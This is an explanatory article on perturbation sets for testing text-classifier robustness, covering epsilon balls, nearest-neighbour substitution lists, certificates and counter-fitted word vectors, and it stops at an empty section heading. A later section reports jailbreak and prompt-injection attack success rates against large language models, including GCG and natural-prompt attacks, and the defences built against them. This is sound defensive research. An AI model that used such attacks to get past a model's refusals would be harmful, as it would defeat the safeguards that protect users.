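# Perturbation sets for testing text classifiers: epsilon balls, nearest-neighbour word sets and their bounding boxes

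## Word vectors, perturbation sets and what a robustness claim means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sport or business for a news story. Most text classifiers are neural networks, and a small edit can change the label they assign even where a human reader would notice no difference in meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report that their network labelled a film review negative when it contained the phrase "I've finally found a movie worse than", and positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

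An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited to cause such an error. A classifier is robust if no edit of an agreed kind causes one, so robustness depends on which edits are allowed. A classifier may withstand every synonym swap and still fail when someone slightly shifts the numbers that represent a word, or the reverse. The perturbation set is the set of all altered inputs that a robustness claim covers, and choosing it is a separate problem. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, counts the choice of properties to prove among the hardest and least discussed problems in the field.

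### From words to scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so the first step is to replace each word with a word vector, or embedding, which is a list of d numbers that represents the word. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) writes this step as a function E from a finite vocabulary W to the space of d-dimensional vectors. A text of l words (w₁, …, wₗ) becomes the sequence (E(w₁), …, E(wₗ)), which contains l·d numbers in a fixed order. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, a public collection with 300 numbers per word, so a 200-word review enters their network as 60,000 numbers.

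The classifier then takes these numbers and returns a score. The simplest model that Jia and colleagues test averages the word vectors of the review and passes the average through a small two-layer network, which outputs a single number. A number above zero means "positive". With more than two labels, the network outputs one score per label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Convolutional and recurrent networks start from the same sequence of vectors but combine them in ways that depend on word order. In all these models, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, explicitly exclude contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it.

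Words with similar uses tend to have vectors that lie close together, so a small change of meaning often corresponds to a small movement in the vector space. The reverse does not hold in general, because most points in the space belong to no word. Jia and colleagues, for example, work with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, which occupy at most 50,000 points in a continuous space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They note that in image work every point in the space corresponds to a valid image. For text, usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a region map back to valid sentences.

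### A toy vocabulary

An invented example makes the definitions easier to check by hand. It has six words with two-dimensional vectors, and a classifier that reads one word at a time. Neither the vectors nor the classifier comes from a trained model. The classifier computes

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.75·x₁ − x₂

and returns "positive" when the result is above zero. For "great", at (0.8, 0.6), the sum is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.1.

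| Word | Vector | Score | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (0, 0) | 0.1 | positive | positive |
| nice | (0.6, 0) | 0.55 | positive | positive |
| fine | (0, −0.8) | 0.9 | positive | positive |
| great | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | positive | positive |
| bad | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.075 | negative | negative |
| long | (0.75, −0.75) | 1.4125 | positive | none |

The classifier correctly labels "bad" and the four words of praise, which serve here as synonyms. The word "long" expresses no judgement of quality, so it has no correct label on its own.

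### The definition of robustness

Let x be an input, M the classifier and B(x) the perturbation set of x. The classifier is robust at x if

for all x′ in B(x): M(x′) = M(x).

For word substitution, each position i in the text has a finite list of allowed words, which Jia and colleagues write S(x, i). The list includes the original word, so any position can be left unchanged. B(x) consists of every text formed by taking one word from each list. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, both state this definition almost word for word, with lists made up of a word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space.

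In the toy vocabulary, let the list for "good" be good, nice, fine and great. The table above shows that f gives all four words a positive score, which is enough to prove that the classifier is robust at "good" over this list.

This method cannot be used on longer texts because the choices at each position multiply. Four options at each of ten positions give 4¹⁰ texts, a little over a million. On IMDB, a widely used collection of film reviews, Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ possible texts per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, which is too many for any computer to go through.

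Papers differ on whether a robust prediction must also be correct. La Malfa and colleagues require that the prediction stay the same, while Jia and colleagues require that it be correct on every allowed text. Bouri and colleagues write both conditions as f(x′) = f(x) = y, where y is the true label. A classifier that returns "positive" for every input never changes its prediction, so it would count as robust everywhere under the first definition. For this reason, experiments usually report robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation.

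Both versions also assume that everything in B(x) deserves the same label as x. Suppose someone adds "bad" to the list for "good". The toy classifier now fails the robustness test because its score falls from 0.1 to −0.075, but the score should fall when "bad" replaces "good". A model that passed the test would be a worse classifier. Jia and colleagues say they choose their lists so that the altered text is likely to be grammatical and keep its label, but the mathematics does not guarantee this.

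### Measuring distance

A perturbation set can also be defined by a distance instead of a list, so that B(x) contains every vector within some distance ε of the original. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference, where a norm is a measure of a vector's length. The two most common norms in the literature are l2 and l∞ ("l-infinity"). The l2 or Euclidean norm is the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries.

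The vector from "good" to "great" is (0.8, 0.6). Its l2 norm is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1, and its l∞ norm is 0.8. In the plane, the points within l2 distance ε of a centre form a disc, and the points within l∞ distance ε form a square with sides of length 2ε.

The choice of norm can change a robustness claim a great deal. Albarghouthi illustrates this by adding one bright dot to a picture of a handwritten digit. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the dot turns a black pixel white, so the altered picture is at distance 1 from the original in both norms. The l∞ set of radius 1 also contains the all-black and all-white images, because every pixel can change fully at once, whereas the l2 set of radius 1 allows large changes to only a few pixels. Similarly, if each of a word vector's 300 coordinates moves by ε, the l∞ distance is ε but the l2 distance is ε·√300, or about 17 times as much. Readers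 therefore need to know both the norm and the scale of the vectors to interpret a reported radius of 0.1.

### Lists, balls and enclosing regions

Three different objects go by the name of perturbation set, and papers often write them with the same symbol.

A neighbour set is a finite list of words that may replace a given word. A person could type every member, and looking a word up in the list shows whether it belongs.

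An epsilon ball is the set of all points within distance ε of one word's vector. Text researchers took the construction from work on images. The ball is defined without reference to any other word, so whether it contains a particular synonym depends on where training put that synonym's vector. For example, an l2 ball of radius 0.7 around "good" contains "nice", at distance 0.6, but not "fine", at 0.8, or "great", at 1, so a proof over this ball would cover only one of the three synonyms.

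An enclosing region is a continuous shape, such as a box, that contains the vectors of all the listed words. It also contains infinitely many points that belong to no word, and it may contain the vectors of unlisted words.

La Malfa and colleagues define both the ball and the box and call each one B(w). This is convenient for an algorithm that has to work with either, but "robust over B(w)" means something different in each case, because only a proof over the box establishes robustness for every listed word.

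### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search for one failure of the classifier. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, state it as the optimisation problem of finding the smallest change to the input, measured by the norm of x′ − x, for which the target label scores at least as high as every other label. If the search over allowed texts succeeds, the classifier is not robust, but a failed search shows very little because a better one might have succeeded. Huang and colleagues warn that good results against known attacks can create a false sense of security for this reason.

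A certificate is a proof that B(x) contains no failure. Huang and colleagues treat finding one as a maximisation problem. For each wrong label, they consider the largest value in B(x) of that label's score minus the true label's score. If this maximum is below zero for every wrong label, the true label has the highest score everywhere in the set. The maximum need not be computed exactly, because an upper bound below zero is enough.

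Their worked example takes the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." and allows up to three typos, each replacing a character with one nearby on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 variants. A heuristic attack tries a selection of them. Exhaustive search tries them all and gives the exact answer, which is possible here only because the sentence is short. Verification bounds the network's output over all of them together, using as much computation as two passes through the network. Over a test collection, the share of texts that a verification method certifies can never exceed the share that survives exhaustive search, which can never exceed the share that survives the attack.

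A classifier's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Jia and colleagues trained one convolutional network on film reviews, with randomly substituted copies added to the training data. It classified 35.2% of 1,000 test reviews correctly under their attack, but they could certify only 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between those figures. For a second network, which they trained specifically to make certification succeed, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%, leaving less than one percentage point of uncertainty.

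### Proofs over a larger region

Certification methods usually work on a continuous region rather than the list of allowed texts, because they can use arithmetic to bound a network's output over a region. The region is an over-approximation, which means it contains every allowed input and some that are not allowed.

Let B be the set of allowed inputs and B⁺ a larger set that contains it. Every point of B is also in B⁺, so if the prediction is correct everywhere in B⁺, it is correct everywhere in B. The converse does not hold. In the toy example, the point (0, 0.5) scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the classifier labels it negative, but no word has that vector. The proof therefore fails for any region that contains the four synonyms and also (0, 0.5), although the classifier is right on all four synonyms.

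A proof can also fail without any real error because most fast methods over-approximate inside the network as well. They compute a range for each score instead of the exact set of reachable scores. In Albarghouthi's example with two labels, if the first score lies between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, the second label wins for every input in the set. If the second range is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the check is inconclusive. Some input may reverse the order, or the ranges may just be too wide.

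Two terms from the verification literature help distinguish these causes. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it always produces one or the other in finite time. Completeness takes a lot of computation. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method could certify. When a complete verifier reports a failure, the network does misclassify a point in the region, so the failure is not just a result of wide ranges.

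That point may still not be the vector of any word. For the toy classifier, a complete verifier can return (0, 0.5) as a counterexample, which would disprove robustness over the region but not over the list. A failing input disproves robustness over the lists only if the vector at every position is the vector of a word on that position's list. In that case, someone can type the text and the classifier will get it wrong. If even one position holds a vector that belongs to no listed word, we still don't know whether the classifier is robust to real substitutions.

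## Epsilon balls around word vectors, and why text work moved away from them

For a word w with vector E(w), the epsilon ball is the set

B(w) = {x ∈ ℝᵈ : ‖x − E(w)‖ₚ ≤ ε},

where ε > 0 is the radius and p names the norm, usually 2 or ∞. In a text, each position gets its own ball, and the perturbation set contains every sequence that takes one point from each.

An epsilon ball suits images because every point in it is a valid input. If every pixel's brightness shifts by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, most viewers could not tell the result from the original, so it should get the same label. The radius is also easy to interpret. La Malfa and colleagues describe it as a change in pixel intensity.

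*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines the allowed changes to images and to text, but only the image definition ensures that the result is a valid input. For an image x, a change δ must satisfy ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and keep x + δ inside [0, 1]ᵈ, so the result is still an image. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) with k numbers each, every token's change must have norm at most ε, and x + δ must lie in ℝⁿˣᵏ. Any n·k real numbers meet that last condition, so the result need not correspond to a text.

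### Adversarial training on word vectors

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) introduced epsilon balls to text classification in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They wanted to use adversarial training, in which each step changes an example slightly to make it harder to classify, then trains the classifier to label the changed copy correctly as well. They perturbed word vectors because a word's raw form, a vector with a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, has no small perturbation.

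They first normalise the vectors. Each vector vₖ becomes

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v),

where the mean E(v) and the variance Var(v) weight every word by its frequency in the training texts. The classifier learns its word vectors during training, so without this step it could learn enormous ones, beside which a perturbation of fixed size would hardly matter. The toy classifier from the previous section illustrates the problem. Double all six vectors and halve the weights, so that f(x) = 0.1 + 0.375·x₁ − 0.5·x₂. Every word keeps its score, but a perturbation of a given length now changes the score by only half as much. Normalisation takes this escape away by fixing the scale.

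The next step is to find the perturbation. Let s be the long vector formed by joining the normalised vectors of all T words, and let p(y | s) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. The worst perturbation r minimises log p(y | s + r) subject to ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε. Nobody can solve this exactly for a typical neural network, so Miyato and colleagues replace the function with its linear approximation, log p(y | s) + g·r, where g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s. The product g·r is smallest when r points directly against g and has the full length ε, which gives

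r_adv = −ε·g/‖g‖₂.

In papers where g is the gradient of the loss, −log p(y | s), the same vector appears as +ε·g/‖g‖₂. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, gives g with little computation.

Finally, they add the loss on the perturbed text, −log p(y | s + r_adv), to the ordinary training loss. A variant called virtual adversarial training compares the classifier's output on the perturbed text with its output on the original, rather than with a correct label, so it can also learn from unlabelled texts.

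The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, and was first trained as a language model. The table gives its error rates in per cent on unaltered test texts.

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
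| Rotten Tomatoes (short review snippets) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not reported |

Adversarial training lowered the error on all five datasets. The virtual variant did worse than the baseline on Rotten Tomatoes. The authors think this was probably because the few short labelled texts had too little influence compared with millions of unlabelled ones. Replacing r_adv with random noise reduced the IMDB error only to 7.20%. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

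Adversarial training also changed which word vectors were close together. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" by cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors, behind only "great" and "decent". After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. The authors explain that a language model places the two words close together because they fit the same grammatical slots, whereas adversarial training penalises a classifier if a small movement of the vectors can reverse its prediction.

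None of these experiments tests the classifier against an attack, and Miyato and colleagues did not claim that their method protects against one. They point out that a perturbed vector does not correspond to any word, and that an attacker presumably cannot access the layer that holds the vectors. They therefore propose the method "exclusively" as a regulariser, a training technique that reduces overfitting. La Malfa and colleagues still count the paper among early work on robustness, and later verification research used the ball as a perturbation set.

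### Choosing the norm and the radius

How far a radius lets each word move depends on whether it limits each word separately or the whole text. Miyato and colleagues limit the whole text. They tuned ε on held-out data and found that 5.0 worked well on IMDB. Their normalised IMDB word vectors have 256 entries with an average square of 1, so a typical vector has length √256 = 16. An average review has 239 words, so a perturbation of size 5 spread evenly moves each word by 5/√239, or about 0.32, which is 2% of that length. If the whole perturbation falls on a single word, that word moves by 31% of the typical length.

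Xhonneux and colleagues instead limit the l2 change to each token's vector to ε, so the total l2 change to a text of n tokens can reach ε·√n. Under the l∞ norm, limiting each token is equivalent to limiting the whole text, because both cap the largest change to any single vector entry. They express ε as a fraction of the average length of a model's token vectors, between 0.05 and 0.1 in their main experiments, so that radii are comparable between models whose vectors have different scales.

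The exact safe radius is easy to calculate for the toy classifier. The gradient of f is (0.75, −1), with length √(0.5625 + 1) = 1.25. The word "good" has a score of 0.1, so the lowest score in an l2 ball of radius ε around it is 0.1 − 1.25ε. This stays above zero for every radius below 0.1/1.25 = 0.08, a limit known as the maximal safe radius. In an l∞ ball, both coordinates can move by the full ε, so the lowest score is 0.1 − 1.75ε and the limit falls to about 0.057.

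The other words are much further away:

| Word | l2 distance from "good" | l∞ distance from "good" | Relation to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.5 | 0.4 | antonym |
| nice | 0.6 | 0.6 | synonym |
| fine | 0.8 | 0.8 | synonym |
| great | 1.0 | 0.8 | synonym |
| long | 1.06 | 0.75 | unrelated |

The certified ball of radius 0.08 contains no word except "good". The certificate is valid, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction for any substitution, even though the classifier is right on all three synonyms.

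Enlarging the ball does not help, because "bad" enters first, at a radius of 0.5, followed by the nearest synonym, "nice", at 0.6 and "great" at 1.0. A classifier that labels both "good" and "bad" correctly cannot be robust over a ball that contains both words. In both norms, any ball large enough to include a synonym also includes "bad".

The layout of the toy vocabulary is invented, but the baseline vectors of Miyato and colleagues have the same defect. In those vectors, "bad" is closer to "good" by cosine distance than "excellent", "fine" and "nice" are.

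### The case for replacing the ball

The l2 ball of radius 1.0 around "good" contains five words and infinitely many other points, an instance of what Casadio and colleagues call the embedding gap. Verification over such a region fails easily. La Malfa and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words in a text that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction even if every other word moves within its ball. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest set at ε = 0.1 was the entire review. Letting any single word move, even "of" or "the", therefore broke the guarantee, though perhaps only at a point that corresponds to no word.

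Words are also unevenly spaced, so a single radius is too wide for some and too narrow for others. An l2 ball of radius 0.7 around "good" contains two other words, "bad" and "nice", but a ball of the same radius around "fine" contains none, since the nearest word, "long", is 0.75 away. Setting a separate radius for each word would require a rule about which neighbours to include, and a researcher with such a rule can simply list the neighbours. The spacing also changes during training. In experiments by Miyato and colleagues, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" grew from 0.361 to 0.463, while the nearest neighbours of "great" moved closer to it.

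The number ε has no linguistic meaning either. A change of 0.1 in a pixel is a tenth of the range from black to white, but a distance of 0.1 between word vectors doesn't correspond to any particular amount of meaning. In the rescaled toy model, with doubled vectors and halved weights, the safe radius around "good" doubles to 0.1/0.625 = 0.16, although both models give the same output for every word. Dividing by the average vector length, as Xhonneux and colleagues do, removes this dependence on scale but still doesn't give the number a linguistic meaning.

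Finally, people attack text classifiers by changing the text. Substituting a word changes the vectors at a few positions by a large amount and leaves the rest unchanged, while an epsilon ball allows small changes at every position. Replacing "good" with "nice" moves the vector by 0.6, which is 7.5 times the safe radius. La Malfa and colleagues report that researchers replaced the ball with "better representations based on actual word replacements".

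### Perturbations that point towards words

Between the ball and the word list came a compromise. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, kept the gradient method but limited the directions in which a vector may move. For a word with vector w and a nearby word with vector wₖ, they define the direction

dₖ = (wₖ − w)/‖wₖ − w‖₂,

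an arrow of length 1 from the first word towards the second. The perturbation is a weighted sum of such arrows, r(α) = Σ αₖ·dₖ, and the method looks for the weights α that increase the loss most, subject to ‖α‖ ≤ ε. To save computation, Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest neighbours of each word and find them afresh at every training iteration.

They had expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but ten directions out of 256 were enough to keep the regularising effect. Compared with their own re-run of the unrestricted method, the error fell from 6.12% to 6.08% on IMDB and from 15.84% to 14.24% on Rotten Tomatoes, but rose from 0.92% to 0.99% on DBpedia.

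The aim was to make the perturbations interpretable. The neighbour with the largest weight shows which substitution the perturbation resembles. In one film review, replacing "this" with "that" changed the prediction from negative to positive, giving an adversarial example that anyone could type. The unrestricted perturbations could not be interpreted this way. For example, in one sentence the word that best matched the perturbation of "practise" was the misspelt "UNFORTUNETELY".

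In another review, the strongest direction led from "better" to "worse", which Sato and colleagues acknowledge might change the correct label. The toy model behaves similarly. With "nice", "fine", "great" and "bad" as neighbours of "good", the weights that lower the score most are proportional to −0.75, −1, 0 and 0.35. Only "bad" has a positive weight. The two weights largest in magnitude are negative and push the vector away from "nice" and "fine", which doesn't correspond to any word substitution.

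Each direction points towards a word, but the perturbed vector need not land on one. Every arrow has length 1 however far away its word lies, so the vector may stop short of a neighbour, overshoot it or land between several. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, restrict the perturbations further. They project each one onto the directions of nearby words with the highest cosine similarity and discard any below a certain size, so that only a few words in a text change. This is closer to what an attacker does, but both methods still use a nearest-neighbour search that does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

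### What the ball is still good for

The epsilon ball has remained much more useful for training than for supporting claims about robustness. Because the ball is continuous, training can use the classifier's gradient to find a perturbation that increases the loss, whereas a list of words requires a search through combinations. The gains in accuracy do not depend on whether the perturbed points correspond to words.

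*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It adds adversarial perturbations to the word embeddings while fine-tuning a pretrained model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

The method takes less computation than searching through texts, but each update still needs several passes through the network. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on separating formal logic from content, tried FreeLB on a smaller model. FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a lighter method that penalises inconsistent outputs. For a larger model, the entry kept the lighter method to save training time.

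### Embedding-space training of large language models

Since 2024, researchers have also used epsilon balls to defend large language models, which write text instead of choosing a label. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the refusal. Adversarial training against jailbreaks takes a lot of computation if every training step has to search for a new text. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the token vectors of a harmful request instead.

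Xhonneux and colleagues take ten gradient steps inside the ball to make a particular harmful answer more likely. They then update the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the perturbed point. Their first algorithm, CAT, also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. Their second, CAPO, doesn't need those conversations because it keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's.

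This use of the ball avoids one objection from classification, that a perturbed input may not keep its meaning. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, observe that the perturbed prompt does not have to, because the aim is to avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Refusing at a point that belongs to no word does no harm, but the objection applies again if the model starts to refuse harmless requests.

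The earlier text-based algorithm, R2D2, needs 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO need 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAT and CAPO reduce computation over a whole training run by a factor of at least 299.

Robustness to perturbations within the ball also carried over to text attacks. On the Zephyr model, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded in 10% of cases after CAT, compared with 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning without perturbations brought no gain, so the improvement came from the perturbations. Across several models, the loss under continuous attack and the loss under a text attack correlated at 0.99, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this figure is based on only about four models. The attack tests also used only 40 harmful requests. The transfer was incomplete,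 as the rewriting attack still often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theory of why the transfer occurs. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from N worked examples in its prompt, while an attacker may shift the last M of them by up to ρ. They bound the model's error under attack by an expression of the order of

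(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. Here ε is the radius used in training, and the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions. For a given matrix, a larger ε makes the expression smaller. The attacker's changes in this model are themselves small movements of continuous vectors, though, so the theorem connects one continuous space with another, and the step to discrete tokens remains an analogy.

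Their experiments on six real models show that the defence can worsen performance on ordinary instructions. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens, from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell much less, from 91% to 77%, while the attack's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%. Fu and Wang propose adding a penalty on unequal singular values, which raised the win rate from 16% to 29% on Mistral-7B but lowered it from 46% to 30% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave the adversarial loss a smaller weight in these runs (0.1 instead of 0.5), so the penalty may not explain all of the difference.

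Ordinary language exposes a more basic gap. Hu and colleagues tested defences with GCG and with natural-sounding prompts that a separate language model generated. They trained their own defence, DAT, on such prompts with continuous perturbations applied. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack drew from Llama3-8B. The last column counts a behaviour if any of five attacks succeeded.

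| Training | GCG | Natural prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous (CAT) | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| Continuous and text attacks (MixAT) | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| Natural prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 23 | 88 |
| Natural prompts and continuous (DAT) | 8 | 32 | 36 |

CAT stops nearly all of the optimised strings but very few of the natural prompts. MixAT, which according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) adds text attacks and takes a similar time to run, helps only a little more. Perturbing the vectors of a fixed set of requests covers the region around them in the vector space, but a request in the past tense or in another language can lie well outside that region. Both parts of DAT contribute, since without the perturbations another of the five attacks still succeeded 88% of the time.

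Hu and colleagues also set the radius to infinity, both for DAT and for their version of CAT, and let the number of gradient steps limit the attack. This avoids tuning the radius, but there is then no bounded perturbation set over which to state a robustness claim.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that continuous training protected a model less well than training on fixed text attacks. They were defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an AI agent reads. For the continuous training, they inserted ten freely adjustable vectors into each training example and tried six set-ups that varied the position of the vectors and the number of optimisation steps. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, against 1.8% after the fixed-text training. In one set-up, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and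 reasoning, was 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after the fixed-text training. The comparison covers one model and one benchmark on which the fixed-text training had left little room for improvement, so it does not show that continuous training fails in general.

Chen and colleagues trained on text attacks for the rest of their work, partly because the attackers they consider supply text, not arbitrary vectors. They also used a new loss function. On a set of agent tasks, an attack that searched through up to 800 injected texts per task then succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against an earlier defence trained on fixed text attacks with the older loss.

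## Choosing the substitutes for each word

A neighbour set lists its words outright, so whoever builds one has to decide which words to include. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Pick a lookup space, which is a collection of word vectors in which to search for similar words.
2. Pick a distance measure, usually Euclidean or cosine distance.
3. Take the k words nearest to the original word.
4. Drop any word that lies beyond a distance cut-off.
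5. Drop any word that fits badly into the surrounding text, usually with the help of a language model.
6. Freeze the lists. Each position gets its list from the original text and keeps it, whatever happens at other positions.

In the toy vocabulary, the three words nearest to "good" by Euclidean distance are "bad", "nice" and "fine". This list contains an antonym and misses "great". The l∞ distance gives a worse list, "bad", "nice" and "long". As with the epsilon ball, changing the size of the set does not help, because "bad" is the nearest word to "good", so every set includes it.

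Nearest-neighbour lists are not symmetric. The three words nearest to "great" are "bad", "nice" and "good", but "great" is not on the list for "good". A proof for a text containing "great" therefore covers a change to "good", but a proof for the changed text does not cover the change back.

The cut-off matters most for unusual words. Every word has k nearest neighbours, even if none of them resembles it, so only a cut-off allows its list of substitutes to be short or empty.

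### Separate vectors for the lookup

The lookup space can differ from the space in which the classifier works. The lookup vectors are needed only to build the lists of substitutes, and the classifier then represents each listed word with a vector from its own space. Jia and colleagues, for example, feed GloVe vectors to their classifiers but search for substitutes in a different set of vectors.

For the toy example, suppose that a second set of vectors, used only for lookup, gives these distances from "good":

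| Word | Distance in the lookup space | Distance in the classifier's space |
|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| great | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| long | 0.9 | 1.06 |
| bad | 1.3 | 0.5 |

With k = 3, the lookup now returns "nice", "fine" and "great". With k = 4, it would also return "long", unless a cut-off such as 0.5 removed it. But the classifier's own vectors have not changed. In the classifier's space, "great" is still twice as far from "good" as "bad" is, so a region drawn there around the listed words may be large.

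### Why antonyms lie close together, and how counter-fitting separates them

Most word vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other in a large body of text. This method relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. But antonyms also appear in similar contexts. For example, "expensive" and "inexpensive" can describe a hotel in otherwise identical sentences.

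Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe before and after they adjusted the vectors:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
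| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

Counter-fitting starts from trained word vectors v and produces new vectors v′ by minimising a sum of three penalties. It measures distance as d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w), which is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular vectors and 2 for opposite ones.

The antonym penalty pushes known antonyms apart. Over a set A of antonym pairs, it is

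AR = Σ max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵤ, v′_w)).

In the toy vocabulary, "great" and "bad" point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine distance of 0.04, so this pair adds 0.96. The penalty reaches zero once the two vectors are perpendicular, and pushing them further apart brings no reward. (The word "good" sits at the origin and has no direction, so cosine distance is undefined for it.)

The synonym penalty pulls known synonyms together. Over a set S of synonym pairs, it is

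SA = Σ max(0, d(v′ᵤ, v′_w) − 0).

The target distance is zero, though a user could set it higher. "Nice" and "great" are 0.2 apart, so the pair adds 0.2 at first and nothing once their vectors point the same way.

The preservation penalty limits how much of the original arrangement the other two destroy. For each word i, let N(i) be the words within distance 0.2 of it in the original space. The penalty is

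VSP = Σᵢ Σ_{j∈N(i)} max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)).

This penalty applies only to original neighbours that end up further apart than they began. When the other penalties move a word, this one pulls its original neighbours along, including words that appear in no synonym or antonym pair. It works against the antonym penalty for antonyms that start close together, such as "great" and "bad".

Mrkšić and colleagues gave the three penalties equal weight and minimised their sum in 20 passes of gradient descent, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. The synonym pairs came from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), which labels pairs of expressions by how they relate. The antonym pairs came from both PPDB and WordNet, a database of English word senses compiled by hand. The two sources gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, an average of less than one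 synonym per word.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result by comparing distances between vectors with human rankings of word pairs by similarity. The rank correlation for GloVe rose from 0.41 to 0.58. WordNet's antonyms alone raised it to 0.52 and the PPDB synonyms alone to 0.46, so most of the gain came from separating antonyms. For Paragram, which had already been trained on paraphrases, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.74. A typical human annotator's ranking correlates at 0.78 with the combined human ranking.

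They also examined 17 pairs that the original Paragram vectors had badly misjudged. Counter-fitting corrected eight, including five that were not among the supplied pairs. It still placed "groom" close to "bride" and "dinner" close to "breakfast". The table above contains similar errors. "Afford" is a verb and cannot replace "expensive", and "BBC" is not a synonym of "British".

Mrkšić and colleagues designed the method to help a restaurant-search system recognise "pricey" as another way to say "expensive" without confusing it with "cheaper", not to test robustness. They treated every word within a fixed radius of a search term as a rephrasing of it, which gives a neighbour set with a cut-off and no limit k.

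Counter-fitted vectors can be built from different starting vectors. The file that Mrkšić distributes with the code started as Paragram, but some later papers describe the vectors they search as counter-fitted GloVe. The neighbours can differ between the two, so anyone reproducing a set of substitute lists needs to know which vectors the builder used.

### The attack that set the usual values

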